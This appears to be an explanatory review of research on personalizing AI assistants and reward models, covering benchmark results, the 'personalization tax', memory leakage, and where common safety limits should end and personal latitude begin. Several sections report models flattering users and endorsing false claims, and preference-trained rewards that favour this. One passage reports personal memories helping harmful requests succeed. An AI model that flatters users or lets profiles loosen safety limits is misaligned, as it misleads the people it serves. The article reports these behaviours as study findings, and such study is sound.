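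A weak shared model can make the room for personalization look larger than it is. On Reddit, the shared model scored 64%, which leaves a gap of 26 points if the ceiling is 90%. The gap is the same for PersonalLLM, where the shared model scored 74% and the ceiling is 100% because the users are perfectly consistent. But the Reddit majority's choices match each annotator's at least 81% of the time, so a shared model that predicted the majority perfectly would leave only three to nine points for personalization. The rest of the Reddit gap comes from the shared model's failure to learn what the annotators had in common.

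### Eight methods compared

The main comparison used reward models trained from Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023. The table gives average accuracy with the largest training sets (35,000 to 100,000 pairs). The last column comes from a separate analysis of individual users, in which most methods had lower averages.

| Method | PersonalLLM | Reddit | *Personalized Soups* | PersonalLLM's minority user |
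|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model, not trained on these users | 62% | 65% | 51% | 40% |
| One model trained on pooled labels | 74% | 64% | 49% | 35% |
| Pooled model with the user's ID in the prompt | 72% | 61% | 50% | 36% |
| Language model shown three similar past choices | 51% | 49% | 48% | 60% |
| Variational preference learning | 74% | 64% | 62% | 35% |
| Group Preference Optimization (GPO) | 81% | 59% | 51% | 81% |
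| One model per user | 86% | 62% | 80% | 71% |
| Shared model with a learned representation of each user | 88% | 68% | 86% | 57% |

Dong and colleagues report differences of up to 36% between methods when users strongly disagree. On *Personalized Soups*, for example, the learned representation scored 86%, while putting the user's ID in the prompt scored 50%. The learned representation also outscored training one model per user by up to six points. On Reddit, the only dataset with real people, it outscored the pooled model by four points and the existing reward model by three.

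The ranking depends on far more data than a real user would supply. With 1,000 training pairs from *Personalized Soups*, training a separate model for each user scored 74%, while the learned representation scored 55%.

The method with the best average was not the fairest. The learned representation performed much worse for PersonalLLM's minority user than a separate model did. GPO did best for that user but fell below 50% for two others. Variational preference learning had exactly the same accuracy as the pooled model for each of the eight users, so either it learned nothing about them as individuals or the published table contains a copying error.

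This test measures fairness to one simulated user. Repeating it with real people requires that several of them judge the same pairs, so most of PRISM cannot be used.

The framework also tests adaptation to new users with 30, 100 and 300 labelled pairs each, which would cost $15, $50 and $150 per user at 50 cents a label. On PersonalLLM, GPO scored 83%, 85% and 85%, while models trained on all of a user's data scored 85% and the pooled model scored 74%. Using the reward model of the most similar existing user gave 73% to 75%, and training the pooled model a little further on the new user's labels gave 71% to 73%. With 30 labels, GPO therefore came within two points of the models trained on all of a user's data, but PersonalLLM's users never contradict themselves, and GPO did poorly on the other two datasets.

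### The personalization tax

The last test checks whether personalization makes a model worse at things every user needs. Dong and colleagues call this loss the personalization tax. They took a reward model that already did well on safety and reasoning, trained it further on individual users' labels, and retested it on RewardBench. They report losses of up to 20% on safety and reasoning.

Their detailed results suggest that personalization was not the main cause. On *Personalized Soups*, safety accuracy fell from 92% to 82% for models trained on one user each, but to 70% for the pooled model. Reasoning accuracy fell from 84% to 77% for the personal models and to 58% for the pooled one. The personal models were also safer than the pooled model on the other two datasets, and on Reddit their safety accuracy did not fall. Much of the loss therefore seems to come from further training on narrow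 or contradictory labels. A fairer measure of the tax would compare a personal model with a pooled model trained on the same labels.

The closest evidence on newer models comes from a study that added personal information to the prompt, with no further training. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 questions on maths, common sense and general knowledge. Adding a user profile lowered accuracy by up to 4.3%. This suggests that the tax still exists but is small for this kind of personalization. It doesn't show how much a newer model would lose if a developer fine-tuned it for one person.

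Wang and colleagues found a much larger effect on the range of advice. They asked models 100 open-ended questions on behalf of 50 invented people, and identified which options would be useful to each person. GPT-5.4's answers covered 87% of the useful options without a profile and 34% with one. Some users would welcome a shorter list, but the omissions also varied with traits such as gender, age and health, in ways that matched social stereotypes.

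### Unwanted use of personal facts

Two 2026 benchmarks test directly for over-personalization. For *OP-Bench*, Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) generated 1,700 questions from long conversations involving 20 people, and two reviewers checked each question. The questions test three failures:

- **Irrelevance:** a user who often talks about cooking asks how HTTP differs from HTTPS, and the answer brings up cooking.
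- **Sycophancy:** the model accepts a false fact, a one-sided moral claim or a memory of something that never happened.
- **Repetition:** the model gives similar answers to different questions about the same interest. The score is 1 minus the average similarity between the answers.

Adding memory lowered overall scores by 26.2% to 61.1%, relative to the same model without it. On the plainly irrelevant questions, GPT-4o-mini scored 99.9 out of 100 without memory, 77.6 with simple retrieval, and 38.0 with MemU, a more elaborate memory system. The drop from 99.9 is partly built into the test, because a model without memory can't mention the user's hobbies, so the difference between memory systems is more informative. Systems often retrieved memories when none was relevant, and models then gave the memories more than twice as much attention as the question, after adjusting for length.

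Tests for repetition make up 52% of the benchmark, but some users might welcome the consistency of similar answers. Hu and colleagues also tried five ways of filtering or condensing memories. These raised *OP-Bench* scores by up to 20%, but the most effective methods often lowered scores on a separate test of useful memory, by up to 8.5%.

*PersistBench*, by Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), covers both sides of this trade-off. It has 200 items on leakage between topics, 200 on sycophancy and 100 where the model should use a memory. Each item combines a question with 4 to 16 stored facts about an invented user. The table gives failure rates for some of the 18 models tested.

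| Model | Leakage between topics | Sycophancy | Not fully using a helpful memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4.0% | 59.0% | 23.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.0% | 87.5% | 2.0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.0% | 88.0% | 53.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 100% | 4.0% |
| Grok 4 | 86.0% | 100% | 5.0% |
| Median of all 18 | 53% | 97.8% | 16.5% |

GPT-4o leaked little partly because it made little use of memory. Claude Opus 4.5 used helpful memories almost every time and still leaked fairly little, so using helpful memories and avoiding leakage are compatible to some extent.

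These rates don't measure how often assistants fail in ordinary use. The team used a search algorithm to find items that made three models fail, then kept those that also made three others fail. It also gave each model three attempts at every leakage and sycophancy item, and counted the item as failed if any answer was bad. If every answer had the same independent chance q of being bad, the failure rate would be 1 − (1 − q)³. A rate of 53% would correspond to a 22% chance per answer, and 97.8% to a 72% chance.

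Pulipaka and colleagues swapped memories between items to check that particular memories caused the leakage, and failures fell to between a half and a twelfth of their original level. They also tried giving the model only memories that were similar enough to the question. The strictest threshold reduced leakage from 50% to 0% and sycophancy from 88% to 14%, but failures to use a helpful memory rose from 20% to 97%.

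### How a score for pleasing users rewards flattery

Users can often recognize unwanted personal references, and users in the earlier memory study liked insistent references less. Flattery is harder to detect by asking users, because they may enjoy it. Suppose Ana believes that antibiotics will cure her cold, and one answer corrects her while another agrees. If accuracy adds 1 to an answer's score for her and agreement adds 1.5, the agreeable answer scores 0.5 higher, and the Bradley-Terry model predicts that she picks it 62% of the time.

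A reward model that predicts Ana's choices well will score the agreeable answer higher. A language model trained to maximize that score will then agree with her every time and win 62% of comparisons with an honest model. Her satisfaction rises as the advice gets worse. Personalization can make this worse by identifying which users most enjoy agreement.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (October 2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues looked for this pressure at three stages of building an assistant. They counted agreement as sycophantic only when the user's claim called for correction or doubt. An LLM judge first classified the claim, then rated the answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. Its verdicts matched the human majority on 92% of 299 examples.

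They began with human preference labels. In Chatbot Arena, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 28.4% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 19.8%, a gap of 8.6 percentage points. The gap was 10.6 points in HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset labelled by crowdworkers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment. Much of this preference is harmless, because users are often right and the answer should then agree with them. But when users made false claims about moral or personal matters, the gap rose to 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, while Community Alignment labellers favoured the less agreeable answer by 2.3 points. People therefore don't always reward flattery, but Ana's case is realistic for some groups of labellers and some kinds of claim.

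The team next tested rubrics for automated judges. It selected 20 appealing values, such as supportiveness, that seemed likely to make a judge favour agreement. It then trained a small Llama model on rubrics that either stressed or suppressed each value. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% when the rubrics stressed the values and 36.9% when they suppressed them. Twenty randomly chosen values had effects in both directions, so the risk depends on how a particular rubric defines a value.

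User profiles had the largest effect. The team wrote 3,298 messages, each designed to tempt a model into agreeing with a particular invented user, and sent them to 14 models. Placing that user's profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 percentage points, ranging from 0.3 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Another user's profile made little difference, so the effect depended on the match between the profile and the message. The increase was only 2.4 points when a long conversation about maths and science came between the matching profile and the message.

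The seven-point increase measures the effect of a profile better than the near-100% failure rates in *PersistBench* do, because it is the difference between results on the same messages with and without the profile. But the users were invented, and the messages were written to invite agreement.

Measuring how personalization affects people requires a trial. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. The chatbot had access to either earlier sessions, a profile from a survey, or no information about the person. How close participants felt to the chatbot, and how competent and useful they found it, changed mainly with repeated use rather than personalization. Without the unpersonalized group, the researchers could easily have attributed these changes to personalization. Personalization did affect how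 people sought advice and shared information. At the stated rates of pay, the trial cost about $56 per participant, the price of 112 preference labels at 50 cents each.

### Testing preferences and limits together

A joint test has to check that a model adapts to the user where it should and stays the same where it shouldn't. *When Personalization Misleads* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) combines both checks in PFQABench. Half of its 1,000 questions require the user's history, and half are factual questions with the same answer for everyone. The paper counts an error as caused by personalization if the model answers correctly without the history and wrongly with it.

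Sun and colleagues also had small language models learn facts by querying larger ones. The small models' final answers were 10.5% less accurate on average when the larger model used a personal history. People might notice mistakes that the small models accepted.

The overall PFQABench score is the average of the personal and factual scores, so a system that scores 90% on one and 50% on the other ties with a system that scores 70% on both. This conflicts with Guan and colleagues' proposal to give universal values priority. A benchmark could give them priority by setting a maximum violation rate for the limits that apply to all users, then ranking only the systems that meet it by how well they serve individuals. Developers can check these limits without taking any of the user's time. For example, if a system passes 300 independent tests in a row, they can be 95% confident that its violation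 rate on such tests is below about 1%.

Those tests should include user profiles, because a model that is safe without one may not be safe with one. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) found that harmless personal memories could make models treat harmful requests as legitimate. Such requests succeeded between 15.8% and 243.7% more often than they did with models without memory. If 10% succeeded without memory, between about 12% and 34% would succeed with it.

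The problem is harder when a user's preferences conflict with their safety. Someone recovering from an eating disorder might ask for a strict diet and prefer short answers without warnings. A brief meal plan would satisfy those preferences but could do serious harm, although the same plan might suit another user. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) addresses such cases by having a judge score advice with and without knowledge of the user's circumstances. *PSG-Agent* (2025) includes a benchmark in which the same request can be safe for one user and unsafe for another.

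A strict test of this would use pairs of users who make the same request and state the same preference, but only one of whom has the medical history. To pass, a system would have to give the diet to the user without that history and withhold it from the other. Someone with medical knowledge would have to supply the correct labels, because the users' own choices can't serve as them, and these labels would cost more than ordinary preference labels.

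### Strict common limits or wide personal latitude

One argument for strict common limits is accountability. If each user's model behaves differently, auditors can't easily establish what the system does, and a fault may affect only a few people. Limits that depend on a user's profile also encourage false claims, such as pretending to be a doctor. And since people sometimes choose flattery, their choices are a poor basis for deciding which protections they can do without.

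The case for wide latitude is that common limits also reflect somebody's preferences. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues that training on pooled preferences imposes the norms of a mostly Western, educated group on everyone else. Uniform limits can also be too loose for some people. *SafeCRS* (2026), a paper on recommendation systems, points out that a horror film may be fine for most adults but harmful to someone with a particular trauma.

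Gârbacea proposes a compromise based on who is affected. Users could freely set tone, length and level of detail, which mainly affect themselves. Facts, safety-critical information and protections for other people would stay the same for everyone, and sensitive or value-laden topics would need extra safeguards. This settles many cases, but not the diet request, where the person harmed is the user who asked. Gârbacea also applies the universal rules to content that could harm the user, so the limits don't depend only on who is affected.

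The evidence supports keeping facts the same for everyone, since profiles made models less accurate and more willing to endorse false claims. When only the user is at risk, letting a profile tighten the limits is easier to justify than letting it loosen them, because a mistaken inference that tightens them leads to needless caution rather than injury. Needless caution also does harm, which may fall mainly on minorities. *Beyond a Global Norm* (2026) warns that overcautious personal filters could suppress dialect, reclaimed language and replies to abuse, while permissive ones could allow more abuse. A fair test would therefore count both kinds of error separately for each group of users.
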